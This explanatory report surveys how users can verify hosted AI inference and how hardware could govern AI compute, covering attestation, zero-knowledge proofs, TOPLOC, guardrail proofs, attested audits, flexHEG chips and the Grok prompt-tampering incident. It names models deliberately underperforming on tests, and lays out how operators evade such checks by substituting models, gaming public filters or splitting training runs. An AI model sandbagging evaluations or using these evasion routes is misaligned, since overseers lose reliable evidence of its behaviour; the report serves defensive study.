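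Cai and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 and found that protection reduced total output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator would prove that it knows weights that produce this answer to this question, and that those weights match a published *commitment*, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The hospital would have to trust the mathematics, the software that checks the proof, and the developer's statement that the commitment belongs to the named model, but it would not have to trust any chip.

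*NanoZK* (2026) describes a method for separately proving each layer, or successive stage, of a model's calculation. The operator runs the model, publishes a hash of the values that pass from each layer to the next, and then generates the proofs. The hospital's client compares the commitment with the announced model and accepts the answer only if every proof is valid.

Checking can take much less work than repeating the calculation. A language model spends most of its time multiplying *matrices*, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that W × X = Y. A checker can choose a random column of numbers r and compare W(Xr) with Yr, and a wrong Y will almost always produce a mismatch. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) discusses this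 check and notes that it needs the weights in readable form. A zero-knowledge system must run related checks on hidden values, which takes the operator far more work.

Some published costs for complete proofs are:

- Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, report proving an answer from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *zkComposer* (2026) tested the same system on a 192-core machine. It took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had generated in 0.095 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.
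- For Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388.3 seconds with a system called zkLLM. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds.
- *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B with another system, zkPyTorch. At that rate, an answer of 130 tokens would take nearly five and a half hours. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the original table reports single-core performance, so more processors might reduce the wait.

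The size of the largest model proved depends on how much of the calculation the proof has to cover. Lim and Yong handled Llama-2-70B by dividing the calculation into 163 chunks, committing to the values between them, and proving only five: the first, the last and three chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a machine with two terabytes of memory. If only one of the other 161 chunks was wrong, the chance of catching it was 3/161, or 1.9%. An operator that used different weights throughout would probably make nearly every chunk wrong, so almost any sample would reveal the substitution. Lim and Yong don't claim that their prototype keeps the weights secret.

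Others have made larger claims, some of which are hard to assess. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, which it describes as a verifiable large-scale language model. noze examined a company's announcement of proofs for Gemma 4 31B and found that it omitted the proving time, the memory required and the name of the proof system.

Sampling also needs a source of randomness outside the operator's control. If the sample depends only on the operator's own commitments, the operator can alter a value, see which chunks come up, and try again until the sample misses the altered part. Lim and Yong found that one such attempt on GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds. The hospital should therefore send its random number only after the operator has committed, and reject second attempts.

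A valid proof can also cover the wrong calculation. Most of these systems prove the calculations of a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, whereas real servers use rounded decimals. Lim and Yong's rewritten model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in about 85% of positions. An operator may therefore be unable to prove an honest answer unless it serves the rewritten model.

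Song, an independent researcher, tries to solve this by proving random parts of the server's ordinary calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and k parts are sampled independently, the chance of catching at least one wrong part is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. If half the work is wrong, ten samples have a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing every wrong part. Song's default settings use 315 samples and allow an operator to get just under half the work wrong in every answer. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

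In Song's tests, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. He also says he has not finished the argument that this version of the proof reveals nothing secret. Allen and colleagues consider even the more practical zero-knowledge systems early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet simply replace ordinary high-volume serving. The hospital might use a complete proof for an occasional disputed answer, but it would be too slow for a doctor waiting at a bedside.

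### Re-running part of the computation

In a third method, a checker who holds the model's weights repeats some of the work. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses each record to 258 bytes. The checker later runs the question and the finished answer through their own copy of the model and compares the values.

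Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because the checker can process the whole text at once, while the server had to produce it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model on strangers' computers, says checking is up to 100 times faster. The project pays for work that passes and penalises work that fails. Its validators can save further effort by checking only a random sample, since the servers can't know in advance which answers will be checked.

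TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, where the exponent is the part of each stored number that gives its rough size. It also compares the remaining digits. In Ong and colleagues' tests, running the same model on different hardware and software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests.

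Despite that score, the method has serious limits. Ong and colleagues expect slight retraining or small changes to the prompt to be much harder to detect. The gap between 16-bit and 8-bit versions was also small, so the method may separate them reliably only when both sides use the same hardware and software. A server can also defeat the method by having a cheap model write the answer, then running the right model over the finished text to produce the expected values.

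The three kinds of proof would therefore cope differently with the same dishonest operator:

| What the operator does | Attestation that covers the weights | Complete zero-knowledge proof | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a smaller model | Hash does not match | No valid proof | Checker detects it |
| Uses an 8-bit copy | Hash does not match | No valid proof for the committed weights | Checker may miss it |
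| Substitutes one answer in five | Client rejects any server without a valid report | No valid proof for those answers | Checker may detect it if it samples one of them |
| Has a cheap model write and the right model read | Measurement does not match | No valid proof, if the proof covers how the model chose each token | Checker misses it |

The hospital has no copy of the weights, but the developer does and could act as the checker. The developer would need the doctor's question and the operator's system prompt, so the hospital would be revealing patients' details to another company. To avoid this, the hospital could mix questions about invented patients into its ordinary traffic and have the developer check only those. If the operator cannot tell them apart, it has to treat every patient as possibly invented. If 2% of all questions are invented and the operator substitutes 200 answers, the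 chance that the developer could check at least one of the substituted answers is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a lighter check that does not need a full copy of the model. The operator commits to all the values in the calculation, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. However, each proof also reveals the weights on that path, which a developer may not want to disclose.

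### Proof that a filter ran

Knowing the model does not tell the hospital whether its answer passed the filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address an operator that advertises a public guardrail but skips it or runs a weakened version. Operators often refuse to publish the rest of their system because their prompts are trade secrets. The researchers' design makes only the guardrail public:

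1. The operator builds the guardrail into a public *wrapper*, a program through which everything else must pass. The hardware measures the wrapper when it loads.
2. The operator then loads its private agent, including the system prompt. The hardware does not measure this part, and the user never sees it.
3. The wrapper applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), where x is the question and r is the answer. The hardware signs a report that contains d and the wrapper's measurement.
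5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes d.

The public code requests a signature only for answers that have been through the guardrail, so a valid report is evidence that the guardrail ran on the answer it covers.

Including the question in d prevents the operator from reusing a report for a different question. Suppose a doctor asks about a child who weighs 7 kilograms. If d covered only the answer, the operator could send "500 mg" with a genuine report from a question about a 70-kilogram adult. Jin and colleagues' demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, leaves out the question. It also supplies a report only when the user asks for one or the agent offers it. The hospital's contract covers every answer, so its client software would have to request a report each time and display only answers that come with one.

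To simulate tampering, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the answer in another 100. The user's check detected the change every time. These trials show that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but they did not cover an attacker who breaks into the protected environment or finds a flaw in the wrapper.

Jin and colleagues ran the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without protection. In the slowest case, the average time to generate an answer rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Each report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in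 memory.

The tests also contain a smaller version of the hospital's original problem. The guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the wrapper used it through an outside company's service. The report can confirm that the wrapper requested Llama Guard, but the user has to trust that the company ran it. Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to accept this. The hospital could instead require the operator to run the classifier inside the protected environment.

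### What a valid proof lets through

Llama Guard's recall on unsafe content in these tests was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe items. Its precision was 0.59, so 59% of the items it flagged really were unsafe. For every 1,000 unsafe items, it therefore caught about 540 and passed 460. It also flagged about 375 safe items by mistake (540 ÷ 0.59 − 540). Since it wrongly flagged 11% of safe items, the test data must have contained about 3,400 of them:

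| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 375 | about 3,035 | about 3,410 |

Each of the 460 could carry a valid proof, because the guardrail did run on it but misclassified it. With this mix of content, about 13% of what passed was unsafe. The share in a hospital would depend on what doctors ask, but the signature would look the same on safe and unsafe answers.

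For this reason, Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. They also expect some operators to attack their own guardrails. An operator can download the public filter, test which wordings pass, and write a private prompt that makes its agent use them. A financial news agent could mislead its readers this way and still show a genuine proof with every answer.

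The private agent might also bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands inside the protected environment. The researchers suggest restricting the private part to prompts, which the system never runs as a program. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community has tested and considers best practice, since few users can judge a filter themselves.

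Such a proof would be much more useful for the hospital's dose filter than it is for Llama Guard. If the model has to fill in a form with a drug, a number and a unit, the filter only compares two quantities, which leaves almost no room for error. A proof that the filter ran would then be good evidence that the dose does not exceed the listed maximum. The proof would have to cover the drug list as well as the program, because otherwise the operator could raise the maximum without changing the measured code.

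### Tying a model to a completed test

A guardrail proof covers one answer at a time. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) aims to let users check that the model they are using has been through a particular test. The developer doesn't want to give the auditor its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to show the developer the test questions, since the developer could train the model on them.

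Both parties therefore send their files, encrypted, to a protected environment. It runs the test and signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. This statement goes into a public transparency log. When the developer later deploys the model in another protected environment, the software compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. This check would also catch an honest mistake, such as deploying the wrong version. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the question, the model and the score.

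The researchers built a prototype that ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nitro Enclaves, which at the time meant an ordinary processor without an accelerator. They report that this cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of about 48. The lower ratio matches a comparison with an ordinary processor without the enclave. They expect protected accelerators to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

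The prototype used a 4-bit copy of the model because of the enclave's limited memory. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets a developer test such a copy and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. Cai and colleagues tried to detect this kind of substitution, but here the developer discloses it. The copy answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a graphics processor, so one version's score only approximates the other's.

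Even with an exact match, the signature authenticates a score but doesn't establish what the score means. The prototype gave the model 500 prompts from a collection of toxic and ordinary chat messages, and a classifier judged 12 of the answers (2.4%) toxic. With so few toxic answers, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%, even if the classifier made no mistakes. Similarly, if a test of antibiotic doses found no errors in 500 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong doses in 10,000 questions.

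The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the test. A model that does well on adult doses may do badly on doses for premature babies. The operator's system prompt and tools can change the answers too, so a hash of the weights does not prove that the hospital is using the system the auditor tested. Some models can deliberately underperform in tests, as Schnabl and colleagues mention, and a signed score would not reveal this. Because the questions stay secret, the hospital has to trust the regulator to have approved sensible ones.

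Trusting the test result also requires trusting the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that users can choose whose signature to trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but every additional machine receives the model's weights and the secret questions, so a flaw in any machine could expose both.

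The signed statements can also serve as evidence after something goes wrong. If the service recommends a dangerous dose, the doctor can give the regulator the question, the answer and the statement that ties them to the tested model. The operator could not plausibly claim that a different model had answered, and the regulator could add the case to the next test. The doctor would have to disclose anything in the question that identifies the patient.

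## Restrictions built into AI chips

If attestation shows that a server is running the wrong software, the hospital can refuse to send it a prompt, but the operator can still use the server for other customers. Some researchers want accelerators that will not do certain work, whoever owns them. Their proposals are mostly meant for governments, which might want to limit the training of very powerful models or keep a dangerous one from spreading, but some of the mechanisms could also restrict the company behind a chat service.

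### Licences that run out

A manufacturer could design a chip that stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence, a short message signed by some authority. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the licence has to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. Blocking a renewal would only make the chip stop sooner.

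Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a detailed design by Petrie, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block works like this:

1. It generates a nonce, as in remote attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. The authority signs a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and tops up a usage allowance.
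4. Computation uses up the allowance. At zero, the block halts the piece of logic it controls, and the chip no longer works properly.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks one by one. Ansari thinks the transistor allowance is tight, because a well-timed voltage pulse can make a failed check appear to pass, and defences against that need extra circuitry.

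A milder scheme, from the research organisation RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1% of normal. It resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for unlocking processor features.

A licence controls who may use a chip and for how long, but not what they use it for. It would not stop the hospital's operator from logging prompts, although an authority that discovered the logging could decline to renew the licence. With three-month licences, the operator could continue for up to three months after being caught. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for honest operators. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can deliver the licence by any route, including a one-way link.

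### Limits on loading and connecting

A developer can also encrypt a model's weights with the public key of one chip, so that no other chip can decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues combine this with rules about use, which they call *controlled deployment*. The chip would run the model only with specified safeguards, and would never release the weights in readable form. For example, the developer of the hospital's model could make the dose filter one of those safeguards, so that the operator could not run the model without it.

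This protection is only as strong as the weakest approved chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a thief may need to break into only one device to extract a model, whereas someone evading a limit on large training runs would have to break into many.

If a manufacturer wired the weights permanently into the chip, nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues see the same problem with approving any model irrevocably, because people may not discover the model's potential for misuse until long after release. The manufacturer could add an expiring licence, but whoever issued it could then turn the model off.

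Limits on connections between chips are meant to stop people from building clusters large enough to train a frontier model. One proposal would keep a chip's traffic with chips outside its authorised group below 1 gigabyte per second. An H100's fastest links carry 900 gigabytes per second. One update to a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes, which a chip can send in about 0.02 seconds at full speed but 20 seconds under the limit. The limit would make ordinary training impractically slow, because chips exchange updates at every step.

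With newer training methods, computers exchange updates far less often. According to Ansari, the computers that trained the INTELLECT-1 model synchronised once every 38 minutes, and a 20-second transfer would add less than 1% to that interval. Ansari therefore has good reason to doubt that such a limit would remain useful. It would also do little to restrict the use of a finished model, because answers contain far less data than training updates.

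### How flexHEG would work

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would combine these restrictions in a two-part system whose rules people could change later. David Dalrymple, who also co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, came up with the concept. The British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025.

The *guarantee processor* is a small computer that sits between the accelerator and everything else. It can read the instructions and data going in and out, encrypt the output for chosen recipients, sign statements about what the accelerator has done, and block forbidden work. Its design would be open source, so that people who distrust the manufacturer could inspect it.

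The *secure enclosure* surrounds the two chips and the accelerator's memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests embedding a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a sensor then triggers erasure of the secret keys. The sensor could also permanently disable the accelerator, for example with a voltage surge. A battery keeps the sensor running if someone unplugs the machine. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

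An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough if inspectors only want to know what a chip has done. Enforcing a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. Otherwise, an owner who no longer minds being caught could break the enclosure open and keep using the chip.

Heat makes the enclosure hard to build. A modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Engineers also can't open it to replace a failed part. Petrie and Aarne think national intelligence services could probably break into the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per chip.

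A quicker version would modify the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers. A country could then add flexHEG to machines it already owns, though probably with the help of the card's maker.

New rules would arrive as software updates. The processor would install an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it, and a minor change could need fewer signatures than a major one. To stop owners from ignoring updates, each licence could specify the oldest version still allowed. An update could also change who must sign the next one.

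### Counting operations across many chips

The most fully developed rule limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari notes that the regulators rely on developers' own figures and cannot check them independently.

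A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each guarantee processor to keep a separate count for every chip whose work has contributed to its data. When processor *i* receives data from processor *j*, it also receives *j*'s list, and for every source *s* it keeps the higher figure:

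Lᵢ(s) ← max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s))

The total is the sum of Lᵢ(s) over all sources. In the example, A's list has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could try to evade a cap on operations per run by saving a half-trained model, starting a "new" run and loading the saved weights as if they were outside data. To prevent this, the processor could be designed to accept large files only if somebody had published their hash at least three months earlier. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, and the nine waits between them would add up to more than two years.

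### What a guarantee processor could check

The processor handles numbers and instructions, so it can enforce exact rules far more easily than rules about meaning. If Petrie and colleagues' design worked as intended, it would cope with some typical rules as follows:

| Rule | Could it check? | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Several smaller models can work together as one system |
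| Send the weights only to listed chips | Yes | One broken enclosure could expose them |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities during training | Yes, that the test ran | The model may underperform on purpose |
| Pass every answer through the approved dose filter | Yes, if the filter runs inside the enclosure | The drug list may be wrong |
| Keep no copy of the doctor's question | Only inside the enclosure | The operator's gateway can copy an unencrypted question before it arrives |
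| Look for software flaws only in order to repair them | No | An attacker's search uses the same calculations |

Petrie and colleagues use the last of these cases to show that misuse depends on what someone does with a result after it leaves the chip. They hope that a better understanding of AI will reveal technical differences between acceptable and unacceptable work, but there are none when the calculations are identical.

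Even exact rules take effort to check. In the approach Petrie and Aarne favour for long-term research, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the processor recalculates a random sample to check whether the declarations are true. This avoids the limits set by Rice's theorem, because the processor checks what has already happened and doesn't have to predict what a program will do. But at 10 kilobytes per second from each accelerator, a million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes of records every second, so the processors would have to summarise the records as they went along.

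### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari reviewed the literature on governing computing power from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering research on hardware security, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits. He rated each on a four-point scale adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed:

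| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Physical inspections; cloud companies refusing customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Estimating a chip's location from its reply time |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation counters on chips; off-switches; flexHEG |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Connection limits in the chip; training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically |

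Location checks are fairly close to deployment because they need little new hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it.

Ansari then judged how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many, and voluntary action by companies. He found that the least mature mechanisms are the ones most needed to verify a treaty, such as operation counters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches. A domestic regulator can rely on cloud companies' records and its own legal powers, but rival states need evidence they can accept without trusting each other.

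The mismatch is only partial, because Ansari counts physical inspection among the core tools of a treaty, and inspections could start immediately. The ratings are also, as he acknowledges, his own judgement of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. At least one detail is out of date. He writes that protected computing does not yet work across several accelerators, but NVIDIA now supports protected groups of up to eight. That is still far fewer than the thousands used to train a frontier model.

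Governments can most easily demand new features in chips while a handful of companies make all the advanced ones. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. In his own rough scenarios, which are guesses, this leverage weakens between about 2032 and 2036. Work started in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, leaving little or no time to spare if the leverage starts to weaken in 2032.

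### Who holds the off-switch

A government that could stop other countries' chips by withholding licences would have enormous power over their economies. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote shut-off and thinks better engineering can't remove it. International nuclear inspectors work with a country's consent and cannot switch off its reactors. The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation would apply more strongly to licensed chips, because they stop working without a licence.

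Petrie and colleagues propose sharing the power to license chips among several governments. Because licences expire, governments can stop a chip by refusing to sign its renewal, so the number of signatures required matters a great deal. If renewal takes *k* signatures out of *n*, any *n* − *k* + 1 governments can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. With five governments and a rule of unanimity, any one of them can do it. If one signature is enough, no government can stop another's chips, but each can also license its own without the others' agreement. Requiring three of five avoids both extremes, though any three governments acting together would then control the other two's chips.

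Another safeguard is a *baseline ruleset*, a minimum set of uses that the chip always allows, even without a licence. It might include small clusters and approved models running with approved safeguards. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips used for answering questions could work this way permanently, so a hospital would not lose its chat service because of a dispute between governments. However, if the baseline turned out to contain a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

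The system could also leave out enforcement and only produce signed statements that owners choose to share. This removes the off-switch, but a government that discovers a breach must then respond by ordinary means.

The proposal protects privacy better than most forms of inspection. The processor can confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the exact figure, the model or the data. Under Dalrymple's original concept, the authorities would not even need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues gave this up for early versions because nobody could justify relying on untested enclosures without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and addresses. They also doubt that early versions could prevent a later update from requiring chips to report on their users. Their defence, that determined governments can already carry out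 comprehensive surveillance, is weak because a system that made surveillance cheaper would probably lead to more of it.

Rival states would also suspect each other of hiding weaknesses in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a secret flaw in its own processor to evade the rules, but either could disable the other's chips by making its processor produce a different output.

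They would also take apart and examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but if it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Such sampling could protect a limit on large training runs reasonably well, but it would barely protect a secret model, because a single bad chip can leak it.

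### Chips without the feature

Built-in restrictions don't affect existing AI chips unless somebody retrofits them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one useless for frontier development. Adding one to four years for design, they expect chips with built-in flexHEG to displace the others 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin work. Until then, governments would have to register large stocks of older chips and look for hidden ones.

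That reply is reasonable for training at the frontier, which needs huge numbers of the newest chips, but much weaker for models that run on ordinary computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that governments should allow developers to publish their models' weights and rely partly on chips to prevent misuse, because restricting access makes poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign cloud companies. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres that offer the graphics processors used for AI. The concern is fair, but controls in chips could also increase dependence, since the countries that make the chips would have most influence over the rules.

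Gomes's own evidence also shows that such controls could do little about published models. Free programs already run compressed versions of them on consumer hardware, which has no guarantee processor. He cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. A limit on large computations would not catch such a small one. Binding the weights to approved chips could prevent it, but only if nobody has already published them.

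## What a user must still trust the operator to do

On an ordinary AI service, the operator can rewrite the system prompt, load a different model, loosen the filter or start logging while the user sees the same text box. The user would learn of such a change only if the operator announced it or the answers became noticeably strange. Attestation, published code and outside audits each reduce the operator's freedom, but they also make the user depend on other people.

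### The Grok prompt change

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI explained that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

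xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that whoever made this change had circumvented it. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had blamed another unauthorised change for an incident in February.

People noticed the May change because it made the answers absurd. If somebody had added a line favouring one manufacturer's antibiotics, the answers would have looked normal and the line might have stayed for months. Outsiders also have only xAI's account of what happened.

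xAI promised further checks on its employees, and IT-Online reports that it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. But publishing a prompt does not show that the server is using it. It also didn't prevent the next failure. In July, about eight weeks later, Grok began praising Hitler, and xAI removed another directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR, in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the toxic answers.

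### Who approves the next version

Suppose the hospital moves to an attested service whose measurement covers the system prompt, the dose filter and the drug list. If an engineer edits the prompt at 3:15 in the morning, the measurement changes and the hospital's client stops sending questions. The engineer can still break the service, but can't change any of those three parts without the client detecting it.

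Someone must still be able to replace the software, if only to repair it, and whoever decides which measurements the client accepts has that power. For Private Cloud Compute, that is Apple, even when the software runs on Google's machines. Apple's two roots of trust and its hardware ledger help establish which machine and program are running, but not whether Apple should have approved the program. A harmful release would pass the same checks as a good one if a court ordered Apple to approve it or a thief signed it with a stolen key.

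A transparency log limits this power by making its use public. In the simplest kind of log, each new entry changes a running hash:

Lₖ = H(Lₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ)

Here eₖ is the measurement of the k-th release and Lₖ is a short value that depends on every entry so far. If the operator later deletes or alters an old entry, all the later values change, and anyone who kept a copy of one of them can detect the change. The client rejects any release that is missing from the log, so the operator can't secretly run a special version for one hospital. The operator could still keep two logs and show researchers only the one that omits the special version. To catch this, the hospital and the researchers need to compare their latest values.

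However, a log accepts harmful releases as well as good ones. Suppose the operator logs a release that copies every prompt to another company, and a researcher finds the copying code three weeks later. The log is strong evidence of what the operator released and when, but if the hospital's doctors ask 200 questions a day, 4,200 questions have already leaked. Under a rule like Apple's, which allows up to 90 days before publication, the researcher might not even have the software after three weeks.

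The hospital could prevent some of this damage by having its client accept only releases that have been public for 30 days without a serious objection. But this would delay repairs too. When the operator fixes a dangerous bug, the hospital must choose between a version with a known flaw and one that nobody outside the operator has examined. It could let an independent reviewer's signature shorten the wait, but then it would have to trust the reviewer.

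### Reading the code, and Thompson's compiler

A public log protects users only if competent people examine the releases, and an operator can publish software in a form that makes this difficult. For example, Google publishes and signs the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, but only in compiled form, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on protected hardware. The source code is private and outsiders cannot reproduce the build, so they have to work out what the firmware does from its machine instructions.

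Suppose instead that the operator publishes everything, and the hospital's engineers read every line and build the server themselves. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why they could still miss a hidden function. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described an attack through the compiler:

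1. The attacker alters the compiler so that, when it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source could spot this. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates its own source.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it, and restores the original source.

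The source code of the password program and the compiler is now clean. Yet every new version of the compiler that people build with the old one contains the alterations, and so does every copy of the password program. A compiler could similarly insert a line that records prompts. A reproducible build would not reveal the line, because the hospital and the operator would both use the altered compiler and get the same file.

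Engineers can partly defend against this by building the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, using the result to build the same source again, and comparing the output with what the suspect compiler produces. A difference would suggest tampering. But the check relies on the second compiler and on the machine that runs the comparison. Thompson also warned that an attacker could hide the same trick in lower layers, including the processor's built-in instructions.

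Any tool the hospital uses for checking would need to be checked with another tool, so the hospital must eventually trust something it hasn't checked. Some choices are still much better than others. For example, a compiler that thousands of competing organisations use is harder to corrupt unnoticed than one that only the operator has.

### The client and the chip makers

Whoever supplies the hospital's client can make it accept any server, so the hospital's own staff should install it and control its updates.

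The hospital could also pay a service to check the reports. According to Google's security review of Intel's TDX, customers may delegate verification to services such as Intel's or Google's own, but "must ultimately own that decision". If the hospital's AI service runs on Google's cloud and Google's service also checks the reports, the hospital is relying on Google both to run the machines and to vouch for them.

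The hospital also has to trust Intel, AMD and NVIDIA not to sign false reports or hide flaws in their chips. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's protection as difficult to inspect. A chip maker would risk its business by helping an operator read a hospital's prompts, so this is probably the least worrying item on the list for most hospitals.

The Ritual employee argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their processors, and that a government could force the chip maker to hand over these keys and the cloud company to hand over the encrypted data. The employee is open about speculating, and bases the argument on national security letters, which are secret US demands for records. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters cover customer records such as names and billing details, so a government would need some other legal power to get prompts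 or signing keys. The risk is still real for a hospital whose own government distrusts the United States, because all three chip makers are American.

Using several operators makes wrong answers easier to detect but secrets harder to keep, as the same post explains. Suppose a hospital sends a dosing question to three services, each with an independent 90% chance of being honest. The chance that at least one is honest, and can expose a false answer by disagreeing with it, is 99.9% (1 − 0.1³). The chance that all three are honest, which the patient's privacy requires, is only 72.9% (0.9³). The hospital could safely use this method for questions about invented patients or general questions that identify nobody.

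### What happens outside the protected environment

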